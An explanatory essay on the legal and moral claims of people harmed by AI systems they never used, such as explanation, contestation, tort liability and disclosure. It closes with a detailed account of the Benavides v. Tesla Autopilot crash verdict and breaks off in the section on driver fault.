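# What AI developers owe people harmed by systems they never used: explanation, recourse and disclosure

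## Who non-users are, and what explanation and recourse mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems affect many people who never use them. A self-driving car hits a woman crossing the road. Screening software marks a man's application for a warehouse job as unsuitable, and nobody at the firm reads it. A shop refuses a student a phone contract because a credit agency's model rates her as likely to default. All three are non-users, people affected by an AI system they did not choose, operate or agree to use. Organisations can be non-users too, such as a company whose servers an AI model breaks into.

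None of the three has a contract with the company that built the software. They accepted no terms of service, so they have not signed away any rights, but they also have no account and no help desk responsible for answering them. Often they do not know that software played a part. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* that many people are regularly subject to decisions that rest on such systems without realising it. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that if a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system.

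The law does not reliably fill that gap. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance in North Carolina, found no instrument in effect that gives a claimant an AI-specific right to learn that AI was used, to challenge its role or to have its error corrected. The state does let people sue over realistic AI-made private images of themselves, both for damages and for an order to destroy the images. General law may still help other claimants, and North Carolina is only one state, but protection there depends heavily on which harms lawmakers had in mind.

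### Developers and deployers

The developer is the company that builds the AI system or model. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as an employer, bank or police force. Sometimes one company is both, as when a robotaxi firm runs its own cars. More often, several companies stand between the model and the person it affects. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) call this an AI supply chain in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, and they include data suppliers, cloud providers, model makers and firms that adapt or monitor models.

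A harmed person usually deals only with the deployer, if anyone. A rejected applicant, for example, gets a letter with the deployer's name on it. The developer wrote its manual and staffed its support line for the deployer, which is its customer. Developers also rarely seek out the people their systems affect. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reports a survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with ten of them. It found that commercial priorities such as customer value and legal compliance mostly drive companies' consultation with stakeholders. Most respondents came from a paid survey platform, so the sample is only a rough guide to the industry.

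Even the deployer may not know what went wrong. Hopkins and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses one company's software to transcribe doctors' dictation and another company's model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The transcription company releases an update that improves its product on average but introduces errors in a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. Because of the faulty notes, the sepsis model underestimates some patients' risk, and doctors respond to them more slowly. Patients see only the hospital, and the sepsis company may not know that the transcription company exists. In such chains each firm can plausibly blame another, and Hopkins and colleagues warn that harmed people may go from one support channel to the next without getting help.

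### Explanation, justification, contestation and recourse

An explanation is an account of how and why a system produced an outcome. Tajouri and colleagues work through one for a loan applicant with an income of 900, a stable job and two recent defaults. SHAP, a standard technique, splits the model's score into contributions from each fact about the applicant. The score starts at a base value of 0.4. The defaults add 0.3, the low income adds 0.2 and the stable job subtracts 0.1. The total of 0.8 is above the bank's cut-off, so the bank refuses the loan.

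That account can be accurate and still not tell the applicant why the bank may judge her with this model at all, or how often it gets people wrong. A justification addresses those questions by giving reasons why it was acceptable to expose her to the system and its errors. Tajouri and colleagues find no explicit requirement for one in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, while the EU's AI Act refers to accountability but does not use the word "justification".

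Philosophers disagree about how specific to the individual case a justification must be. Huang and Grote (2026) hold in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that it concerns the use of the model as a whole, across everyone it might be used to judge. On their view, the evidence is the model's track record, its fairness between groups and the legitimacy of the rules behind it, which experts have to assemble because ordinary people cannot. They attribute to Dishaw (2025) the opposing view that a justification must convey the reasons for the particular decision. A rejected applicant would presumably want both, but whether she has a moral claim to either is a separate question.

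To contest a decision is to challenge it as wrong, and a system is contestable if it gives people a working way to do so. The decision subject is the person a system makes or supports a decision about. Huang and Grote define contestability by whether the decision subject receives enough information to justify demanding that the decision-maker revoke the decision. Alfrink et al. go further, requiring the system to stay open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life, including during its design. Under their definition, a bank's system is not contestable if the bank gives someone their full file but has no one to read the reply.

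Developers and deployers bear the burden of proving that a model is reliable, but a decision subject who contests a result has to find the error herself, as Huang and Grote note. According to Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, explaining the system to her is not enough, because contesting a result also requires transparency about the rationale. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) adds that a decision-maker and a decision subject may disagree about what counts as a useful justification.

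Recourse ordinarily means any way for a harmed person to get correction, reversal or compensation. Machine-learning researchers use the term "algorithmic recourse" more narrowly, for changes a person could make to get a different result from the same model. Huang and Grote give the example of a job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got him an interview. He can act on that next year, but this year's rejection stands. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes algorithmic recourse, which takes the decision as correct, from contestation, which starts from the presumption that it may be mistaken. If the applicant did do the internship and the software misread his CV, advice to do another is useless to him. Neither idea is much use to the woman in the road, because she has no decision to reverse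 and nothing about herself to improve.

Her needs fit better into the typology that Hopkins and colleagues propose, which covers four kinds of response to harm from AI supply chains:

| Response | What it does | In the sepsis example |
|---|---|---|
| Recourse | Halts the harm | The hospital stops using the sepsis model |
| Repair | Corrects the harm, aiming to restore the earlier state | The transcription company fixes its software |
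| Reparation | Compensates for the harm | Someone pays patients for pain and lost income |
| Prevention | Reduces the harm before it happens | Suppliers test and disclose updates before release |

"Recourse" here means only stopping the harm, which is just part of its ordinary meaning. The table also shows a problem for non-users. Switching off the model and fixing the software protect the hospital and its future patients, but they do little for a patient whose treatment has already come too late. She needs reparation, and Hopkins and colleagues think any redress requires that the parties agree to it or have no choice but to accept it, and that it be technically and legally possible. Someone with no contract and no market power has little leverage to secure agreement, so she has to rely on tort law.

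### Negligence and strict product liability

Tort law is the set of rules courts use to remedy harm that people or companies wrongfully cause. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, sets out the elements of the two tort claims most relevant here. An invented case illustrates both. A company builds delivery robots that travel on pavements and sells them to a supermarket chain. A woman who has never shopped at the supermarket is walking home at dusk when one of the robots drives into her and breaks her wrist.

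To win in negligence she must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, each as more likely than not. A duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain others. She should have no trouble proving duty, because a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with the company, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain. A pavement robot foreseeably puts people on the pavement at risk.

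Breach means the company did not take that care. Suppose its own tests showed the cameras missing people in dark coats at dusk, and it sold the robot anyway. A jury would compare this with what a reasonably prudent developer would have done. Choi (2024) writes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that following industry practice is no complete defence if the whole industry is lax. But AI developers may not share a settled view of good practice. Choi thinks the standard for doctors and lawyers, who must follow their profession's established customs, may suit AI better for now. That standard would give developers more latitude and make the woman's case harder where those customs are poor.

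To prove causation, she must show that she would have escaped injury but for the company's failure (factual causation) and that the harm was not too remote or unforeseeable (legal causation). The company might reply that better cameras would have missed her too. Arguing that the software's behaviour surprised its own makers would be a weaker defence, since Choi expects courts to hold a developer responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls. Damage is the simplest element, and it includes her wrist injury and the resulting medical bills and lost wages. If the robot had missed her by a centimetre, she would have no claim, however reckless the company was.

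Under strict product liability, she would not have to prove carelessness. She would have to show that the defendant sold the robot and sells such products commercially, that the robot was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused her injury. She would not need the company's test results to show what its engineers knew, though the results might help her prove the defect. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) describes this liability as covering injury to "a buyer or third party", so it does not matter that she bought nothing. One reason for the rule is that a business can usually bear or insure the loss more easily than the person it injures.

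"Strict" somewhat overstates it. Choi observes that notions of reasonableness now govern most of American products liability law, which brings it close to negligence. Liability also depends on what counts as a product. The robot does, but van der Merwe and colleagues report that American courts have most often held that software on its own does not, though the case law is thin. English law is similar. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded that strict liability currently applies to AI only inside tangible products, according to Whittaker in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* The EU has rewritten its rules on this point.

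The woman's claim also gets harder against companies further back in the supply chain. If the robot runs on another company's general-purpose model, the taskforce thinks that company is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee, while the maker of a narrowly targeted application probably would be. Choi suggests that some American courts might go further and hold that the developer of a free, widely available service owes no duty to distant victims it could not foresee at release, though others would treat foreseeability as a matter of causation.

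### Financial loss and distress

Suppose the robot then topples over in the doorway of a café, which has to close for the afternoon. The owner loses the afternoon's takings but has no property damage. A passer-by who saw the collision sleeps badly for months. The same failure harmed them both, but they will find it much harder to recover compensation than the woman with the broken wrist.

Courts often dismiss claims for pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from an injury or damaged property. Such losses are diffuse and hard to quantify, and judges fear that one mistake could bring unlimited claims. They also reason that people should settle these risks by contract. A minority of courts allow economic claims that they can confine to an identifiable group, and courts have often made exceptions for data-breach cases. Claims for distress alone often fail too, unless the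 distress comes with a physical impact or physical symptoms, although Choi notes that courts have relaxed this requirement somewhat. Some scholars trace the preference for physical injury to a historical bias towards the kinds of claims that men brought.

English law reaches a similar result in a different way. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's summary of the taskforce's consultation draft, a claimant who has suffered only economic loss must show a special relationship in which the defendant assumed responsibility towards them. A bank's adviser may have such a relationship with a client, but the maker of a scoring model will rarely have one with a stranger the model scores.

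The argument from contract is weak for non-users. It makes sense between two companies that could have negotiated over who bears a loss, but the man the software screened out had no chance to bargain with its developer, whose name he probably did not know. His loss is a wage he never earned, and the student's is a phone contract and some humiliation. People like them are unlikely to win an ordinary negligence claim, and most of their legal protection comes from statutes on discrimination, credit and data protection.

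### Compensation, challenge and disclosure

Tort law, contestability research and incident disclosure meet different needs. A tort claim can bring compensation, but only after the harm, and sometimes years or decades after filing. Contestability research is about giving people a way to challenge decisions made about them, ideally while the job or loan is still available. Disclosure provides the knowledge that something happened, without which a person is unlikely to sue or object. It takes two forms. An incident report is an account of a harm or near miss that a company publishes or sends to a regulator. Notification means telling the harmed person or organisation directly. A company can do one without the other.

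Public acknowledgement of AI harms is far more common than repair. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 incidents from a public repository of AI harms. In 51% of them, the responsible party made some communication, such as an apology or an explanation. Only 15% brought any form of remedy, and 6% mentioned compensation. A language model did most of the classification, and it agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions in a test sample. The repository relies mainly on news coverage, so it may miss unreported settlements and understate the share of remedies.

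## Why a person who never chose the system is owed a justification

Few of the AI incidents that Xiao and colleagues examined ended in any remedy, but that does not show that the companies owed one. If a customer complains, a company can answer that he accepted the product's risks when he signed up. It needs some other reason for imposing those risks on someone who never used the product.

Consent is often a poor answer even for people who deal with the deployer directly. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) points out that consent has to be informed, which it cannot be when someone does not know about the system. It also has to be voluntary, but sometimes the only provider of a service uses such a system, and nobody can reasonably expect people to go without the service. Poor and marginalised people are more likely to be in that position. The student who wanted a phone contract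 could perhaps have tried another shop, but the woman crossing the road was never offered a choice.

### Risks that run one way

The American legal scholar George Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, started from the premise that everyone has a right to roughly the same degree of security from risk. He argued that people endanger each other by driving or keeping dogs, for example, and that when these risks roughly balance, each person bears their own losses. Making everyone pay for the harm they cause would only replace the risk of injury with the risk of liability. But when one party exposes another to a risk greater than, and different in kind from, any the other imposes in return, the first party owes compensation if that risk results in harm.

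In Fletcher's standard example, a pilot who crashes into a house pays for the damage even if he flew carefully, because homeowners pose no danger to aircraft. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other equally, so one who sues the other over a collision has to prove negligence.

Someone who imposes a risk can owe compensation even when taking the risk was reasonable. In a Minnesota case from 1910, a ship's captain kept his vessel tied to someone else's dock through a two-day storm because putting to sea would have been reckless. The court agreed that he had acted reasonably but still made the ship's owner pay for the $500 of damage to the dock. Fletcher contrasts this approach with what he calls the paradigm of reasonableness, under which a victim gets nothing if the risk did more good than harm. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Fletcher (1986) later described the first approach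 as Kantian and the second as utilitarian.

Under Fletcher's test, the woman in the road has a strong claim. She puts the robotaxi's owner at almost no risk, so the owner should compensate her even if no one was careless. Someone driving another car would have to show that the robotaxi drove abnormally badly. The test also seems to support a claim by a company whose servers a model breaks into. One of Fletcher's leading cases is *Rylands v. Fletcher*, in which water from a new reservoir burst through into a neighbour's coal mine.

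Fletcher accepts unavoidable ignorance as an excuse, so a developer might argue that nobody could have predicted what its system did. In a Utah case, blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm into killing 230 of their young, and the court dismissed the farmer's claim because nobody could have anticipated this. But Fletcher thinks the excuse seldom helps people who blast rock or spray crops, since they usually know the characteristic dangers. A developer that knows its model sometimes behaves unpredictably is in much the same position. Fletcher also holds that victims keep their right even when the excuse is good, and he suggests that they might have priority in a social insurance scheme.

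Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to care whether only one party imposes a risk on the other. He argues that this matters less than how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity, and that these considerations override it. For most non-users, this changes the argument more than the result. The woman could have done little about the car's software, while its developer could have done a great deal. It is less clear who benefits, because she gains too if the cars make her streets safer.

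Compensation does not by itself make anyone answer for what happened. In *Torts as Wrongs*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) define a tort as a legal wrong that one party does to another and that injures her. They hold that tort law gives her the power to act against the wrongdoer, which they call civil recourse. They object to the common view that tort law exists to decide who should bear a loss, noting that some claims succeed without proof of any loss, while others fail although the defendant foreseeably caused one, as the café owner's claim probably would. In *Recognizing Wrongs*, they add that the state has a political obligation to provide this law. *Morality and Institutional Detail in the Law of Torts* (2021) describes their principle as allowing a person whose legal right has been violated to "enlist the state's aid" against the violator.

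A robotaxi company that promptly and without question paid every pedestrian its cars injured would seem to satisfy Fletcher. But if the company had ignored tests showing that its cameras failed at dusk, and paid an injured pedestrian only on condition that she not sue, she would lack the right to sue that Goldberg and Zipursky think she is entitled to. If the company had done nothing the law forbids, she would have a claim on Fletcher's account but not on theirs. Their theory relies on the law's existing list of wrongs, so it cannot show what the list should contain. It does support a modest duty of disclosure, since nobody can use a right to sue without knowing whom to sue.

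### Decisions made about a person

Neither account applies well to the man whose application the software screened out. He suffered no injury in the ordinary sense, and an employer may lawfully turn people down. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes an argument that fits him better.

Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Justifying the limit requires showing that it protects a weighty and widespread interest, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes no cost that anyone could reasonably reject. The interest Vredenburgh identifies is "informed self-advocacy". People need to know the rules to meet them, challenge mistakes, and have some say in what the rules are. This matters most in hierarchical institutions, where officials hold power over people who cannot reasonably avoid the institution.

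Vredenburgh describes how Washington, D.C. began scoring its teachers with a proprietary model in 2009 and fired some of them partly because of the results. The teachers could find nobody to explain why. Another of Vredenburgh's cases is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. All of them required personality tests, and he got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised that this might be discrimination based on Behm's bipolar disorder and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh thinks most people without a lawyer in the family would not have complained, even with the same information. A layperson cannot learn from a result alone what the employer thought the test measured, or why that should matter for the job.

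Vredenburgh therefore concludes that decision-makers must give two kinds of explanation. A causal explanation tells people what generally leads to the result they want. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for having and applying it. The normative kind is close to a justification, although Vredenburgh does not require reasons that every citizen would accept.

The right to an explanation varies with the stakes. Vredenburgh considers a credit refusal more serious than one employer's rejection, and takes no position on whether most hiring decisions need an explanation. So the student refused a phone contract may have a stronger claim than the job applicant, unless there is evidence that the employer discriminates. *No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases people have no such right, including for specific bureaucratic decisions. If that is correct, the rejected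 applicant can't rely on this argument, but the woman in the road still has her claims to compensation and civil recourse, which don't depend on a right to an explanation.

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl focus on the decision-maker's conduct rather than the subject's need for information. They argue that decision-makers owe the people they judge duties of consideration, which concern both what the decision-maker knows and how she acts on it. Using an opaque system sometimes violates those duties, and that counts heavily against using it. For example, a recruiter might reject an applicant because his score is 31, without being able to say which facts about him bore on the job. Even if the score is accurate, it is hard to say that she considered him. If that is a wrong, it happens when she rejects him, whether or not he finds out, and a later explanation would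 not undo it.

These duties fall most naturally on the deployer, who makes the decision. Zimmermann (2019) notes that the people who owe an explanation may not be the people who owe a justification. The employer has to say why it uses screening software at all, but perhaps only the developer can say how the software reached 31. A developer that sells a tool for judging people without giving its customers a way to account for the results makes it hard for them to meet their obligations.

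None of this applies directly to the pedestrian, because nobody made a decision about her. But Vredenburgh's argument still supports a claim against the government. One of its central examples is the American practice of agencies publishing proposed rules with their reasons and inviting public comment. A government that lets driverless cars onto public roads is likewise making a rule she cannot avoid, so it owes her its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. Her other claims are against the company, for compensation and for an answer in court.

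### "Safer on average"

Developers of driverless cars can often give the powerful reply that their system kills fewer people than the human drivers it replaces. To test this reply, suppose human drivers kill 100 pedestrians a year in a region of a million people. When automated cars replace every human driver, the number falls to 60.

Anyone who wants to ban the cars has to justify 40 more deaths each year. Fletcher would not support a ban either, because he holds that society may need to distribute risk unequally and that the victim's right is to compensation.

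But the 60 people killed by the cars would not all have been among the 100 killed by human drivers, because software and people make different mistakes. If 45 of the 60 would have died either way, the cars save 55 people and kill 15 who would otherwise have lived, for a net gain of 40 lives. The change is a disaster for those 15 and their families. Usually nobody can tell which victims they are, so the company cannot honestly tell any particular family that their relative would have died anyway.

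The company's best response is that nobody knew in advance who would die, and that the change cut each person's risk from 100 in a million to 60 in a million. If the woman's own risk fell that much, this is a real justification for exposing her, and probably the best one available. It depends on everyone sharing the improvement, which the total does not show. Suppose 200,000 of the region's people often walk after dark, and the cameras are poor at night:

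| Group | People | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with automated cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often walk after dark | 200,000 | 20 | 30 |
| Everyone else | 800,000 | 80 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100 | 60 |

If a company's self-driving cars cut road deaths by 40% overall but raise the risk to people walking at night by half, the company has given other people a reason to welcome the cars, but has given the night walkers no reason to accept them. In *What we informationally owe each other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham judge an automated system by whether the people subject to it could reasonably endorse it, given its reliability, the stakes and how the burdens are distributed. A cleaner who walks to a night shift might well refuse to endorse these cars.

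Even if the risk fell for everyone, the average does not show that the company took reasonable care. Suppose ten of the 60 died because of a camera fault that the company knew about and could have fixed cheaply. The company would still have to answer for those deaths even if its cars were safer than human drivers, just as a driver with an excellent record still has to answer for running a red light. Its car should be compared with the one it could reasonably have built. The average also does not show who should bear the cost of deaths that reasonable care would not have prevented. In the Minnesota case, the captain also made the safer choice, and the shipowner still had to pay for the damage to the dock.

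### The cost to useful products

If developers have to pay, useful products may become more expensive or arrive later. But if the company paid £2 million for each of the 60 deaths in the earlier example, the total would be £120 million a year, or 12p a ride over a billion journeys. Passengers can bear that more easily than 60 families can bear the whole loss.

The objection is stronger when the rules treat people and machines differently. If human drivers pay only when they were careless, but the car company pays for every death, the law makes the safer option more expensive. If that delayed robotaxis by a year, 40 more people would die. Fletcher's test avoids this if courts apply it to both human drivers and robotaxis, since a pedestrian poses as little danger to one as to the other. A public fund could also pay the families without raising fares. The objection is about who should fund the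 compensation and is not a reason to deny it to the families.

Vredenburgh considers a dilemma in which a detailed, personal explanation costs the decision-maker too much, while a general one is too vague to use. The proposed solution is to describe the rules at a high level and give people free expert help in using them. An organisation could keep its complex model and explain it with a simpler approximation. Australia's welfare system, for example, wrongly accused people of owing money because it assumed they earned their annual income evenly through the year. Once campaigners publicised that general method, people with seasonal work could correct their debts without knowing how the system had handled their own file. Vredenburgh accepts that some explanations would still cost too much, and would rule out opaque systems in certain high-stakes cases, such as when people face punishment or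 lose an entitlement and have no way to learn the rules.

### Human opacity, gaming and trade secrets

People are often opaque too. A manager may not know why he disliked a candidate, and may lie about it if he does. Vredenburgh argues that the right to explanation covers any institution of the relevant kind, so an opaque bureaucracy owes explanations too. The manager's failure to explain would be an odd reason to excuse the software. *Conceptualising Contestability* adds that institutions have worked hard to understand how human decisions go wrong and to build safeguards against those errors. Automation can remove those safeguards. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people refused for "failure to cooperate" could no longer call a caseworker to find out which document was missing.

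The worry about gaming is better founded. If applicants know that a tool rewards the word "leadership", they will all write it, and the tool will stop distinguishing between them. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) defines gaming as strategic behaviour that wins people results they do not deserve. By that definition, people are not gaming when they take a course to become better qualified or use the rules to avoid an unjustified refusal. Trade secrets raise a similar problem, because a developer has less reason to invest if competitors can copy what it has to reveal.

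Cofone and Strandburg take both costs seriously, but they argue that regulators should not take a company's word for them, since secrecy also hides bias and shoddy work. They would start with information that carries little risk. Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 30% of qualified women. Publishing those two figures would not help anyone fake a CV or give competitors anything to copy. The gap would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, so the company would have to justify the pattern or reveal more. It might disclose the main design choices and the nature of the training data, or show sensitive details only to a chosen audience. An applicant would see less than an auditor but would still learn that she had grounds to complain.

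The gaming objection hardly applies to the woman in the road, who gains nothing by fooling a car's cameras. The developer can still claim that its crash data and software are trade secrets, but a court can address this by letting her lawyers and experts examine them under a confidentiality order.

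## A bystander killed by a car on Autopilot: Benavides v. Tesla

On the night of 25 April 2019, Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo were standing beside their parked Chevrolet Tahoe at a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla Model S ran a stop sign and hit the Tahoe at about 62 miles an hour, and the Tahoe hit them. She died and he was severely injured. They had no part in the driver's decision to buy a Tesla or switch on Autopilot.

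Beth Bloom, the federal judge in southern Florida who heard the case, set out the evidence in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), before deciding which claims a jury could hear. Autopilot is driver-assistance software that keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed, while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Autopilot alone would not exceed 45 miles an hour on that road, but the driver, George McGee, was also pressing the accelerator. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

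If McGee had looked up, he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds' driving at his speed. The car's computer detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alert about them and never applied the emergency brakes. McGee accepted that stopping was his job, but he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle when on Autopilot.

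### What the plaintiffs said was wrong with the car

Benavides's estate sued Tesla in April 2021, and Angulo followed in 2022. They sued McGee separately, and he settled. Bloom threw out claims that Tesla had manufactured the car defectively and had misrepresented what it could do (Fortune, 2025). Two strict liability claims went to the jury: that Autopilot's design was defective, and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly.

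Florida has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It fails the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product unreasonably dangerous. The second test suits bystanders better because it counts risks to anyone, while the first judges even a stranger's safety by what buyers expect.

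The plaintiffs' main complaint was that Autopilot worked on roads it was not meant for. Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane country road where people often walked and cars often stopped.

They also criticised how the car checked that drivers were paying attention. It sensed their hands on the wheel and locked them out of Autopilot if they ignored repeated warnings. McGee had triggered 23 lockouts in three months. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and carry on with Autopilot. On the night of the crash he had already been locked out once and was one chime away from a second lockout. The plaintiffs also said the car should have warned him about the Tahoe or braked for it.

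Tesla had reason to know about the first two problems. After investigating a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and get better at detecting inattentive drivers. It sent the recommendations to six manufacturers, including Tesla, which did not respond.

### How bystanders came to have a claim

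In the nineteenth century, someone injured by a carelessly made product could generally sue only a seller with whom they had a contract. New York's highest court abandoned that limit in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer, and he was thrown out when one of its wooden wheels collapsed. Buick argued that it owed him nothing because it had sold the car to the dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care if its product is likely to endanger life when carelessly made and it knows that people other than the buyer will use it.

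MacPherson was still a user. When American courts began holding manufacturers strictly liable in the 1960s, they had to decide whether that liability extended to people who had never used the product. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a nearly new car swerved across the road, allegedly because its drive shaft had come loose, and hit an oncoming car. California's Supreme Court allowed claims on behalf of the people in the other car as well, reasoning that bystanders deserved, if anything, more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect a product and choose a reputable maker. Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor Co.* (1976), after a reversing road grader hit a woman on foot.

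This history explains why Tesla could not use McGee's agreement against Benavides and Angulo. Before first turning on the steering function, McGee had to use the touchscreen to accept its limitations. A person can accept risks that way only for himself, not for strangers at the roadside who never saw the screen.

A driver's failure to read warnings can still damage a bystander's case. Under Florida law, an inadequate warning cannot be the legal cause of an injury if the person it was meant for never read it, unless the manufacturer's own failure kept them from reading it. McGee had not opened the manual. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had made it hard to reach by providing it only on the touchscreen, and that the alerts in the car were also inadequate. Tesla pointed out that McGee had not read the paper manuals for his earlier cars either. Tesla seems right on that point, but it is odd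 that the family of a woman killed by a car could lose a claim because the driver, a stranger to her, did not read his manual.

### The verdict

The jury gave its verdict on 1 August 2025. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), it held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and it set the compensation for Benavides's parents at $59 million. Angulo's was $70 million, making $129 million in all. Tesla had to pay only its own share:

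- 33% of $59 million is $19.47 million for the parents.
- 33% of $70 million is $23.10 million for Angulo.

Together that is $42.57 million. The other $86.43 million was McGee's share, and he had already settled. Few private drivers could pay anything close to that. Dividing damages by fault is fair between two wrongdoers, but if one of them cannot pay, the loss falls on a victim who did nothing wrong. Some American states avoid this by letting such a victim collect the full damages from any one wrongdoer, who can then pursue the others for their shares.

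The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. This brought Tesla's total to $242.57 million, which most news reports rounded to $243 million. Florida allows punitive damages only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which is much harder to prove than strict liability.

### Capping the punitive damages

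Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to overturn the judgment or, failing that, to apply this cap. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* quotes their request to limit the award to three times the "net" compensatory damages, meaning Tesla's share after fault is divided.

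The size of the cap depends on how "net" is read. If the cap is three times the full $129 million in compensation, it is $387 million, and the jury's $200 million punitive award is well within it. If it is three times Tesla's $42.57 million share, it is $127.71 million, and the award has to fall by $72.29 million. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution allows no more than one dollar of punitive damages for each dollar of compensation in a case like this.

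| Limit on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Jury's award, within three times $129 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.57 million |

Tesla has the better argument on the cap. The statute refers to damages "awarded to each claimant entitled thereto", and the judgment awarded the plaintiffs $42.57 million from Tesla. Tesla (2025) argued in its motion after the verdict that if the cap used the full figure, a company 1% responsible for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages. The Florida Supreme Court used the net figure in a 2023 tobacco case, although it did not expressly decide what the cap means. The argument for the full figure is that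 a company's misconduct is no less serious because someone else also behaved badly, yet the net figure lowers the cap as the driver's share of the blame rises.

Fortune (2025) later reported that Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million. Even if punitive damages were limited to an amount equal to Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the company would owe $25 million more than the settlement offer. Refusing the offer will save Tesla money only if the court removes or drastically cuts the punitive damages, or overturns the verdict on liability.

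### The crash data

The plaintiffs needed the car's records to show what it had detected. Electrek reports that Tesla told them the crash data did not exist, and that an independent researcher then recovered it. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* reports that a Tesla software engineer could not explain at trial how Autopilot data about the crash was permanently deleted or moved.

Tesla denies a cover-up. In its motion, it said that Bloom had already rejected the accusation that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith and had found no prejudice to the plaintiffs. It also said the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that the relevant data survived. Bloom let the jury hear about the episode but ruled that it had no bearing on punitive damages because it happened after the crash. Electrek reports that in October 2025, two months after Tesla's motion, she sanctioned the company for "willful"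 and "deliberate" violations over the data.

Whatever Tesla intended, the family needed a lawsuit, an outside researcher and expert witnesses to get the records, and the trial began more than six years after the crash. If Tesla had accepted the $60 million settlement offer, there would have been no trial. Many similar cases had ended before trial because Tesla settled them or courts dismissed them. The EU's new product liability rules let courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence, but American courts can do that too, and an order achieves little if the company says it has no such evidence. Crash reports to regulators do not solve this problem either.

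Even with the data, the explanation was incomplete. The plaintiffs' lawyers used the data to make a video showing what the car had detected. One of their experts, Mary Cummings, thought the video clearly showed that the car had malfunctioned, because it had recognised the obstacles and done nothing. But she could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed independently.

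Tesla, however, said the detection came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for developing future features and could neither steer nor brake. It said the emergency brakes responded only to vehicles directly ahead in the same lane, because braking for objects elsewhere would cause false alarms and perhaps other crashes. If that is right, the car worked as designed, which answers the claim that it malfunctioned but not the claim that its design was bad.

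The family learned a great deal from the evidence, but they never got an authoritative account of why the car failed to stop. Juries do not usually give reasons for their verdicts, and Tesla complained that nobody could tell which of the plaintiffs' theories this jury had accepted.

### Driver fault

Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator and his eyes off the road. In the 75 seconds before impact, the car had given him one audible alert and four visual warnings, including one that the car would not brake while he was accelerating. Tesla found in tests that none of the top-rated cars of 2019 would have avoided the collision. Of more than 70 models with similar technology, only one, a Cadillac with hands-free driving, restricted the roads on which drivers could use it.

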